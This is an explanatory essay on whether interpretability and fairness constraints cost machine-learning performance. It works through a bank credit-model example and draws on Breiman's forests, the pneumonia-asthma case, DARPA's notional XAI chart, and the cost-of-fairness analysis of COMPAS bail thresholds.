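# Is there an unavoidable trade-off between AI performance and ethical or interpretable AI?

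## What the trade-off claim says, and what complementarity says

In machine learning, programs learn to make predictions from recorded examples. Many researchers and policymakers believe that a system people can understand will predict less well than one they cannot. Some also believe that systems perform worse if they must treat groups of people equally, and that language models perform worse if developers train them to be safe. These are versions of the trade-off thesis, which holds that making a system more interpretable, fair or safe reduces its performance, meaning how well it does its task on a stated measure. For language models, the trade-off is called the alignment tax, which covers both the capability a model loses and the extra cost it incurs because its developers trained it to be safe or helpful.

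The opposing view, complementarity, has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the goals need not conflict, since a model can be interpretable or fair and still perform about as well as any other. In the strong form, the goals advance each other, so work on interpretability or fairness also improves the system's performance. Part of the literature uses "complementarity" in a different sense, to mean that a person and an AI system together decide better than either would alone.

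The trade-off claim has influenced both regulatory advice and spending. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) told financial regulators that advanced models often predict better at the expense of explainability, and that guidance to banks should openly recognise possible trade-offs between the two. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online publication, many organisations invest in opaque tools because they assume these are intrinsically superior to simpler ones.

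### A bank picks a credit model

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. Its analysts build a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. No loan officer can follow that sum, so the ensemble is a black box. A vendor's simple formula would also be a black box if the vendor kept it secret. The analysts also produce a rule list: refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year; of the rest, refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income; approve everyone else. This is an interpretable model because a person can work through it by hand. Other standard examples are the single decision tree and the generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input.

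The bank could also keep the ensemble and run a separate method on the trained model to explain its outputs post hoc. Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, score how much each input, such as income or credit history, contributed to an output. Counterfactual methods look for a small change that would have reversed the decision. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the lender tells an applicant that it would have approved the mortgage had the average debt been 15% lower. Without any such explanation, staff can only answer as Apple representatives reportedly did when they said "It's just the algorithm" to a customer who complained about a credit decision.

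Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, but they don't all use the same definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works inside and "explainability" for why it gave a particular output, and they note that the US standards agency NIST swaps the two meanings.

"Performance" also needs a definition. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) uses "performance" rather than "accuracy" because accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is one of several measures a developer might choose. A bank may care more about whether the model ranks applicants correctly by risk, or whether 10% of the applicants given a 10% chance of default do default. Under any measure, performance means the result on cases that were not in the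 training data.

The law may add a fairness rule, such as a parity constraint, which requires some rate to be equal across groups. For example, the bank might have to approve the same share of men and women, or refuse equal shares of the men and the women who would have repaid. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, lists three ways to enforce such a rule. Developers can make it a hard condition in training, add a training penalty for breaking it, or set a different cut-off for each group after training.

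### The inequality and the accurate set

Interpretability has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to reason about any loss of performance from requiring it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) avoids this problem by leaving the term undefined. It assumes only that someone can judge whether each model is interpretable for the audience and task at hand, and it treats an interpretability requirement as a limit on which models the developer may choose. Fazelpour treats parity constraints the same way.

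Let H be the set of all models under consideration and H_C the subset that satisfies the constraint. Write L(h) for the loss of a model h, a number that falls as the model errs less. Then:

min L(h) over H_C ≥ min L(h) over H

The best model in H_C also belongs to H, so the best model in H does at least as well. This inequality holds for any constraint, including one unrelated to ethics or interpretability.

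The sign is "greater than or equal to", so the two sides may be equal, or so close that nobody cares. To make "so close" exact, Fazelpour defines the accurate set, which the literature also calls the Rashomon set. Let h* be the best model in H and ε (epsilon) a tolerance that the user picks:

H_A = all models h in H with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

If H_A and H_C have a model in common, the constraint raises the lowest achievable error by at most ε; otherwise, it raises it by more than ε. Suppose the bank has four candidate models and has measured the error of each on the same applicants.

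| Model | Type | Error | In the accurate set, ε = 1 point | In the accurate set, ε = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black box | 14.0% | Yes | Yes |
| B | Black box | 14.3% | Yes | Yes |
| C | Rule list | 14.6% | Yes | No |
| D | Rule list | 19.0% | No | No |

Here H_C consists of C and D. The lowest error under the constraint is 14.6%, so requiring a rule list adds 0.6 points of error, or 60 more mistakes in every 10,000 applications. With a tolerance of one point, the accurate set includes every model with an error up to 15.0%. C is in this set, so the bank can use a rule list and the added error is within what it has already declared negligible. With a tolerance of half a point, the limit drops to 14.5% and no rule list qualifies. For the same models, then, a trade-off "exists" at this bank only if its tolerance is below 0.6 points.

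The tolerance should be at least large enough to cover differences that could be due to chance. If the bank tested its models on 1,000 applicants, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a gap of 0.6 points could easily be luck, even allowing for the fact that all the models faced the same applicants. With 100,000 applicants, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points. Above that minimum, the tolerance is a policy choice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators might admit complex models that fall somewhat short of explainability standards, with safeguards, where their performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones, but they don't specify how much better. As a milder first step, they would have developers justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler challengers in a variety of scenarios.

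Model D shows how easily a bank could misjudge the performance loss from interpretability. If the analysts had stopped after building D, they would have estimated the loss at five points. If they had compared the average black box with the average rule list, they would have got 2.65. Both estimates would be wrong because the inequality compares the best model of each kind. On a chart of error against interpretability, A and C make up the Pareto frontier, the models that nobody can improve on one measure without loss on the other. B and D are off the frontier because A outperforms B and C outperforms D.

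Many post-hoc explanation methods work on any model, so a bank that relies on them removes nothing from H, and as Fazelpour points out, no trade-off with accuracy arises. The worry is then whether the explanations are reliable. A demand for explanation can still narrow the choice of model indirectly. For example, if the bank must attach a confidence interval to every prediction, its statisticians can justify those intervals better with logistic regression than with a deep neural network.

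### Three claims under one name

"The trade-off" can mean three things, and people often switch between them. The first is the inequality, which is a theorem. The second is the claim that interpretable or fair models perform much worse in practice, which only measurement can settle. The third is the claim that society has to choose between the underlying values, such as sound lending and fair lending. This last claim also assumes that the loss and the constraint capture those values.

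The theorem only weakly supports the other two. Crook and colleagues define the trade-off thesis as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance "necessarily decreases" its explainability, and vice versa. The inequality does not imply this. The bank that replaces D with C cuts its error by more than four points without losing any interpretability. A trade-off can become necessary only once a developer has reached the frontier, and few can be sure that they have. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, say they know of no proof that a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists. They contrast this with the impossibility theorem, which shows that certain statistical measures of fairness are incompatible. They attribute the difficulty partly to the concepts, since accuracy has a narrow definition while the meaning of interpretability changes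 with the context.

### Where the inequality stops

The inequality compares the loss of the best model in each set, on one fixed measure and for fixed data. Applying it to real models therefore assumes a search that finds the best model. Under these conditions the strong form of complementarity is impossible, because no constraint can lower the minimum loss. Defending the strong form requires a case where one of the conditions fails, and there are many such cases.

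The inequality holds for each performance measure separately, but the model with the lowest error may not rank applicants best or give the best-calibrated probabilities. A constrained model can therefore outperform h* on a measure that neither model was optimised for. The bank may also be measuring the wrong thing if what matters is the decision a loan officer makes after seeing the model's output.

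Failures of search can hurt either interpretable or unrestricted models, and Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case in which they hurt the interpretable ones. Most people would call a rule readable if it has the form "refuse if any of these three conditions holds", where each condition is a string of yes-or-no tests joined by "and". Yet under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn an accurate rule of this form from examples. Efficient learning becomes possible if the algorithm may return a much longer formula, built from every combination of three tests. A short rule just as accurate as the long formula exists, so by the inequality, requiring interpretability loses no accuracy, but the developer has no practical way to find that rule.

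The condition on data matters most for complementarity. A bank never has the truly best model in a set. It has the model that looked best on its own past loans, and some of the patterns in those loans are accidents. Dziugaite and colleagues split the true error of a trained model into two parts:

true error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, the one a developer with unlimited data would find. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model using a limited sample. By the inequality, a constraint can never lower approximation error, but it can lower estimation error because a smaller set of models offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

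In an invented example, the best possible black box would err on 12.0% of applicants and the best possible rule list on 13.5%. Because the bank has only 2,000 past loans to train on, the error rate rises by 3.5 points for the black box and 1.0 for the rule list, to 15.5% and 14.5%. The rule list is therefore more accurate on new applicants by one point. With a million loans, both increases would shrink almost to nothing, and the black box would be more accurate by about 1.5 points.

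Estimation error is at most twice the largest gap, over all models in the set, between error on the training sample and true error. With high probability, that gap is at most a constant multiple of √(d/m), leaving aside a term that depends on how high the probability is. Here m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest collection of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. A subset cannot have a higher VC dimension than the whole set, so the upper bound on its estimation error is no higher. But the bound does not determine the actual estimation error on a given bank's loans. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur, depending on whether the fall in estimation error outweighs the rise in approximation error.

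Any benefit from the constraint shows up only on new cases, because on the training sample a search that finds the best fit will always do at least as well without the constraint.

### How large the cost is in practice

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much performance models lose under monotonicity, a constraint that lenders like. Under this constraint, a higher debt burden may never lower the predicted risk, and a better credit score may never raise it. Koklev trained boosted ensembles with and without the constraint on five public datasets, using three software libraries and the same data splits for both versions. The measures included AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. The table gives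 the percentage by which each got worse under the constraint, averaged over the libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss in AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
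| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The performance loss ranges from nothing to an amount a bank would notice, and on the Polish data it looks small or large depending on the measure. It does not vary with sample size as simply as the invented figures might suggest. The two largest datasets show almost no loss. With that much data, the constraint can do little to reduce estimation error, so it must be excluding very little of value, since risk does rise with debt.

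Koklev suspects the reason is that the Polish dataset has few firms and many constraints. It may also be that many of the "correct" directions for its financial ratios fit the data poorly to begin with. That would help explain why, when Koklev reversed the direction of every constraint, the loss in AUC rose about a hundredfold on Give Me Some Credit, to 21.2%, but only 1.6-fold on the Polish data.

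There is little evidence that the constraint improved anything. One library gained 0.5% in AUC on German Credit, the smallest dataset. The theory allows for such a gain, but with 300 test cases it could be chance. The only clear gain is a 0.2% better Brier score for the same library on Lending Club, where its AUC got slightly worse. Koklev also used one split per dataset, so the uncertainty estimates leave out variation between training samples. The measured losses come from adding one desirable property, monotonicity, to ensembles that still contain hundreds of trees. A full rule list might reduce performance more.

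Results of this kind are easy to misreport. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) also puts monotone constraints on a boosted model of Lending Club loans. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the team's work as a proposal for improving both prediction and interpretability, but the paper's abstract reports that the constrained model underperformed. The constraint pulled all predicted probabilities towards the average and lowered those of actual defaulters more than those of people who repaid. The abstract doesn't give the size of the shortfall. Koklev found a loss of about 0.1% using the same software library and loans from the same lender, so a constrained model can underperform by an amount most lenders would accept.

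### Whether the values conflict

A large measured loss of accuracy would still not show that the bank must give up one value to have another. The bank wants to know who is able to repay, but its records only show who defaulted. If its collectors declare late payers in one district in default sooner than late payers elsewhere, the records contain label bias, a systematic error in recorded outcomes that falls more heavily on some groups than others. The more closely a model fits these records, the more it reproduces the collectors' habits. A parity constraint would lower the model's measured accuracy but might well make its decisions better reflect who is able to repay. Fazelpour argues that in such cases the apparent trade-off is a reason to examine the data before debating how much accuracy to give up.

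Measures of interpretability can also fail to capture what people want from it. People usually want a simple model so that they can trust it, contest it or catch its mistakes, but simplicity does not always help. Fazelpour cites research in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. If a simple model does not serve the bank's purpose, the bank gains nothing in return for any accuracy it gives up.

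Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a genuine trade-off. The two goals must be impossible to satisfy together, and the choice between them must be hard, with each option better than the other in some respect. At a tolerance of one point, the bank's case fails the first condition because rule list C meets both goals. A case fails the second condition when one goal clearly matters more than the other. Grote and Buchholz think this is true of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They argue that scientists are so far from understanding how proteins fold that accurate prediction comes first for now.

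Finance practitioners' descriptions of their own choices fit the second condition better than a sliding scale. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites, and saw a system that lacks either as a liability, however transparent. Speed and cost then limit what is feasible, and ease of understanding decides whether staff will use and defend the tool. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common this outlook is, but a bank that shared it would reject D for its errors before weighing anything else. If the law also required reasons that no ensemble could supply, the bank would have to reject A and B too, leaving only C.

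## Before 2017: how accuracy and interpretability came to be seen as opposed

The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman gave an influential account of the conflict between accuracy and interpretability in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He was mainly criticizing how his colleagues worked. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed that their data came from a formula of a known type, such as a linear regression, and then estimated its coefficients. The other 2%, whom he had joined during thirteen years as a consultant, treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new cases well. Breiman complained that the majority drew conclusions from formulas whose predictions they seldom tested. He granted that the great attraction of these formulas was the simple picture they gave of how inputs affect outcomes, but he set out to show how much accuracy statisticians could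 lose by choosing that simplicity.

### Trees against forests

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a reader can trace the path to any prediction. A random forest combines many such trees, often 50 or 100. The program grows each tree on a slightly altered copy of the training data and considers only a few randomly selected inputs when choosing each question. The forest then predicts whatever most of its trees predict. Because the trees make different mistakes, the majority is usually right more often than a single tree, but nobody can follow 100 trees at once.

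Breiman compared forests with single trees grown by CART, a method he and three colleagues had published in 1984. For the five smaller datasets, listed first in the table, he held back a random tenth of the cases for testing, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The five larger datasets came with separate test sets.

| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | Error, single tree | Error, forest | Share of errors removed |
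|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 11.2% | 5.5% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |
| Glass | 214 | 9 | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Soybean | 683 | 35 | 8.6% | 5.7% | 34% |
| Letters | 20,000 | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 36 | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Shuttle | 58,000 | 9 | 0.062% | 0.007% | 89% |
| DNA | 3,186 | 60 | 6.2% | 3.9% | 37% |
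| Digits | 9,298 | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |

The forest made fewer errors on every dataset, but the benefit varied greatly. On the diabetes data, it misclassified about 8 fewer patients out of 768. On the shuttle data, it made one error instead of nine in 14,500 test cases, a reduction of 89%. In percentage points, the forest improved most on the two tasks of recognising written characters.

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict between interpretability and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better, and stated it generally: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

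His table shows only how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a CART tree over a forest, and CART trees are just one kind of interpretable model. A more accurate interpretable model could make the loss much smaller. Bradley Efron, one of four statisticians who replied to Breiman in the same journal, also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard".

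Breiman himself did not think people had to choose between accuracy and interpretability. People want an interpretable model to get reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and he thought the more accurate model supplied better information. He therefore advised aiming for accuracy first and then working out why the model predicts well, which is the order that post-hoc explanation follows.

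He illustrated this with the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that every patient would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression on all 19 inputs misclassified 17.4% of patients, and a random forest misclassified 12.3%. To find out which inputs mattered most to the forest's predictions, Breiman shuffled the values of one input at a time among held-out patients and measured how much the error rose, an early form of feature attribution. Shuffling inputs 12 and 17 raised the error most. Inputs 7 and 11 had seemed most important from the regression coefficients, but a regression on those two alone misclassified 22.9% of patients, more than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone would survive.

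One result in this example weakens the dilemma. Breiman's logistic regression on input 12 alone misclassified only 15.7% of patients, fewer than the regression on all 19 inputs, presumably because its estimation error was lower. The forest was still more accurate, but only by 3.4 percentage points, or about five patients. The 15.7% is probably slightly too low, since Breiman had chosen the input using the same patients. He had also needed the forest to identify that input, so here a black box helped him find a better simple model.

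### Many models with the same accuracy

Breiman also described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models often have almost the same error. He named it after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models generally come within 1% of the best one's error. Each gives a different picture of which inputs matter. Breiman could also remove a random 2–3% of the training data and get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

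Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against his colleagues' formulas. As Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the effect implies that statisticians cannot determine which model generated their data. One remedy he proposed was to average many competing models, which makes the results more stable and can make them more accurate, but also makes them harder to interpret. Defenders of interpretable models later drew a different lesson: if many different models reach nearly the same high accuracy, some of them may be simple.

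Bruce Hoadley, another of the four respondents, already had an example from his work at Fair, Isaac, an American credit-scoring company whose clients insisted on models they could interpret. A scorecard assigns points to each range of each characteristic, such as the number of recent late payments, and adds them up, so it is a kind of generalised additive model. Hoadley fitted scorecards by logistic regression and found that versions with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. He kept the smallest, which had 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. It also outperformed a simpler, more traditional scorecard, both on the original test data and on samples from one, two and three years later. Some extra complexity had therefore improved performance while keeping the model in a form that clients could read.

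Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception and that interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a computer scientist at a money management firm who predicted stock prices with large neural networks, fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs, and showed clients the trees to keep them happy. Hoadley's account could not settle the disagreement, because he gave no error rates and worked for a company that sold scorecards. Neither man had evidence on how often a readable model could match a black box.

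### Asthma and the neural network

David Cox, another respondent, objected that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays. Breiman agreed that such predictions are unreliable without some understanding of the underlying process. A medical project had already encountered this problem in the mid-1990s.

The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method the researchers tried, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, the network ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

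A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Asthmatics face a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. Caruana (2017) added in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

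Suppose that 25% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if treated at home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. If hospitals send nearly all asthmatics to intensive care, asthmatics' recorded death rate will be close to 5%, and a model that fits the records well will predict that they have less than half the average risk. A hospital that uses this model to decide whom to send home will send home asthmatics, and their death rate will rise towards 25%. The model correctly predicts deaths under the old treatment policy, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without intensive care.

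The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthmatics from the training data or dropping the asthma input, but they worried that the network had learned similar errors that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The researchers therefore used only models they could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

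The AUC of 0.86 measured how well the network predicted deaths under existing care. Caruana (2022) pointed out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on a test set from the same hospitals if it predicts that asthmatics are safe. The unedited model might suit a health insurer, which wants to forecast what will happen under usual care, but it might endanger patients if doctors used it to choose their treatment. Nobody knows how much accuracy the team gave up for interpretability in answering the hospitals' question of how to treat patients.

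### An additive model beside the black boxes

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Their model has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, b is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that gives the risk points for one input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The last sum covers pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A reader can view each pair as a heat map. The program first fits the single-input curves with shallow decision trees, then ranks the pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. The team kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all.

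To score a patient, the program looks up one value for each term and adds them to the baseline. A total of zero corresponds to a 50% probability of death, and a total of −2.2 to about 10%, roughly the average risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so a doctor can remove a term without biasing the predictions as a whole.

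The team also used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. This dataset had 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs. The table gives the AUC of each method on both tasks.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
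| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosted ensemble) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Neither black box had a meaningful lead on either task. The additive model's lead on pneumonia could be due to chance. The test set contained only about 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The table also does not include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues mention that the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it at about 0.86, level with the additive model.

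The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see from the asthma graph that the model lowered asthmatics' risk scores. The doctor could then delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. The graphs also revealed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern without anyone knowing. Caruana and colleagues discovered from the heart-rate curve that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because staff had entered zero for normal or unmeasured values.

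A doctor's edits would probably make the model's advice safer but lower its AUC on the historical test set, where asthmatics did survive more often. But Caruana and colleagues did not test whether doctors shown the graphs would catch such errors or correct them well. They also cautioned that the curves describe correlations, which can change when someone adds or removes an input. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for a person to follow easily, so the team sorted the terms for each patient and read the few that raised that patient's risk most.

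Despite these results, the team did not reject the trade-off. They opened by writing that "often a tradeoff must be made" between accuracy and intelligibility, and presented their method as a way to give up less of one to get the other.

### DARPA's chart

A year later, the trade-off became a premise of a large funding programme. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, the US military research agency DARPA described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, but included no measurements of it. DARPA's examples were deep learning, which is accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees, which are easier to explain but less accurate. It supported the claim with a short history of the field, in which early AI programs reasoned in logical steps that they could print out as an explanation, but were expensive to build and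 too brittle for the real world. Later programs learned from data and worked better, but were harder to explain.

The programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the well-known chart the following day in a briefing for prospective applicants. His slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), show "Prediction Accuracy" on the vertical axis and "Explainability" on the horizontal axis. Techniques are placed between the two, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The chart has no units, datasets or error rates, and Gunning marked it "notional". In a 2017 update under the same title, he changed the vertical axis to "Learning Performance". Gunning and Aha still called it a notional graph in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019).

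Gunning could hardly have plotted data on the horizontal axis, because researchers had no agreed measure of explainability. DARPA's call described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as "a research challenge in its own right" and asked applicants to propose their own measures. On the vertical axis, giving each technique a single position hides how much its accuracy depends on the task. In Breiman's table, the forest's lead over the tree ranged from less than a tenth of a point to almost eleven points. The chart does not name generalised additive models, which had just matched black boxes on two hospital tasks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, later criticised the chart.

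DARPA proposed three research strategies to give developers a range of options between performance and explainability:

- Deep explanation: change neural networks so that they learn features people can understand.
- Interpretable models: develop methods that learn readable structures, such as rule lists or causal models. DARPA wanted these "even if their performance is less than optimal".
- Model induction: probe a black box from outside and fit a simpler approximation to its behaviour, as LIME does.

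Two of the three strategies thus started from black boxes. Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, or $26 million to $96 million in total over four years. DARPA eventually chose twelve teams, one of them to study the psychology of explanation.

The original plan might have produced data for the chart. An evaluator was to test the teams' systems on common problems, measure both performance and the effectiveness of explanations, and do the same for existing techniques as a baseline. The managers later decided that a variety of tasks would be more valuable, so the teams never competed on common problems. They ran user studies instead, with about 12,700 participants. According to a 2021 presentation on the National Academies website, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was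 hard enough for help to matter.

Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers maintained that the assumed tension had been consistent with research results at the time. But they also reported evidence for the strong form of complementarity, in which explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to produce explanations gives it more feedback, which encourages it to learn better representations of the world. They gave no figure for the improvement and acknowledged that it may not always occur.

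Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, one of the funded teams, had reason to doubt the performance scores themselves. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that many of the agents they worked on, which learn by trial and error, seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. A high position on the chart's vertical axis would have been misleading for such agents.

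### From notional chart to common advice

Surveys of the field brought the chart to a wider audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, redrew it to plot model interpretability against accuracy and marked the area where they hoped XAI would improve on existing models. They described the aim as "an optimal balance" between interpretability and performance. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) repeated DARPA's idea of a space of options between the two, and described the greater effectiveness of modern AI as "counter-balanced by a loss of explainability". Gunning had marked the chart as notional, but *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) described transparency versus performance as the most common trade-off that designers of machine learning systems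 need to make.

Other reviewers were more careful. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, warns that complicated models are not necessarily more accurate, particularly when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. It describes a trade-off as likely where the pattern to learn is complex and there are enough varied data to learn it.

### The evidence in 2016

The evidence available when DARPA issued its call fits that distinction fairly well. Black boxes had their clearest advantage in perception. In 2001, Breiman cited a system of more than 1,000 trees that misread only 0.7% of handwritten digits, close to the limits of human error. On tables of medical or financial records, forests had beaten single trees, sometimes by a wide margin, but single trees were not the best readable models available. Additive models had matched or slightly beaten the black boxes they were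 compared with on one credit dataset and two hospital datasets. These three results were enough to refute the idea that a readable model always predicts less well, but not to show how often a developer would find one that predicts as well as a black box. That would have required comparing the best models of both kinds across many problems, which neither Breiman nor DARPA had done.

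## From 2017: whether fairness costs accuracy

Researchers cannot agree on a measure of interpretability, but they can write a fairness rule as an equation and derive the resulting loss of performance before measuring anything. The best-known derivation is about bail. In many American courts, judges see a risk score when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. One scoring program, COMPAS, rates defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, excluding race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white ones. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked out how much public safety a court would lose by removing such disparities.

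### One threshold or several

Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, given everything the court knows. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, counted in violent crimes. At c = 0.25, a policymaker would detain up to four people to prevent one crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the result of a decision rule its immediate utility:

u = average over defendants of d × (p − c)

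Here d is 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 if it releases them. At c = 0.25, detaining someone with a 40% risk adds 0.15 to the total, and detaining someone with a 10% risk subtracts 0.15. The court therefore gets the highest utility by detaining everyone whose risk exceeds c and nobody else, so the same threshold applies to defendants of every race.

Now suppose the court must detain the same share of two equally large groups. At a common threshold of 25%, it would detain 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. To bring both to 30%, it might have to raise the threshold to 32% for group 1 and lower it to 18% for group 2. It would then release people in group 1 with risks between 25% and 32%, and instead detain people in group 2 with risks between 18% and 25%. Each swap would add about 0.07 expected violent crimes, or about seven per hundred swaps.

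Group-specific thresholds still satisfy the rule with the least loss of utility, because within each group the court should detain the riskiest people first. This is also true of predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates. The court must detain the same share of each group's harmless defendants, meaning those who would not commit a violent crime. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk while releasing people from the same group with a 40% risk. On average, nine of the ten are harmless. The court could instead release those ten and detain fifteen of the riskier people, of whom nine would also be harmless on average. The false positive rate would stay the same, and the court would detain five more people but prevent six crimes instead of one. Since c is less than one crime per person, utility rises.

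A parity constraint reduces accuracy unless the best thresholds for the two groups are the same. They can differ even when the groups have the same average risk, because a group with more members at the extremes of risk will have more members above a high common threshold.

### The cost in Broward County

To measure the loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They counted a defendant as dangerous if police arrested that person for a violent crime within two years. Their risk model, a logistic regression that left out race, had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. For each fairness constraint, they looked for the safest rule that satisfied it and detained 30% of defendants, and they averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

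| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative, so if released defendants committed 100 violent crimes under the single threshold, they would commit about 109 under equal detention rates. Under the single threshold, 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among defendants with no later arrest for violence, 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants were detained.

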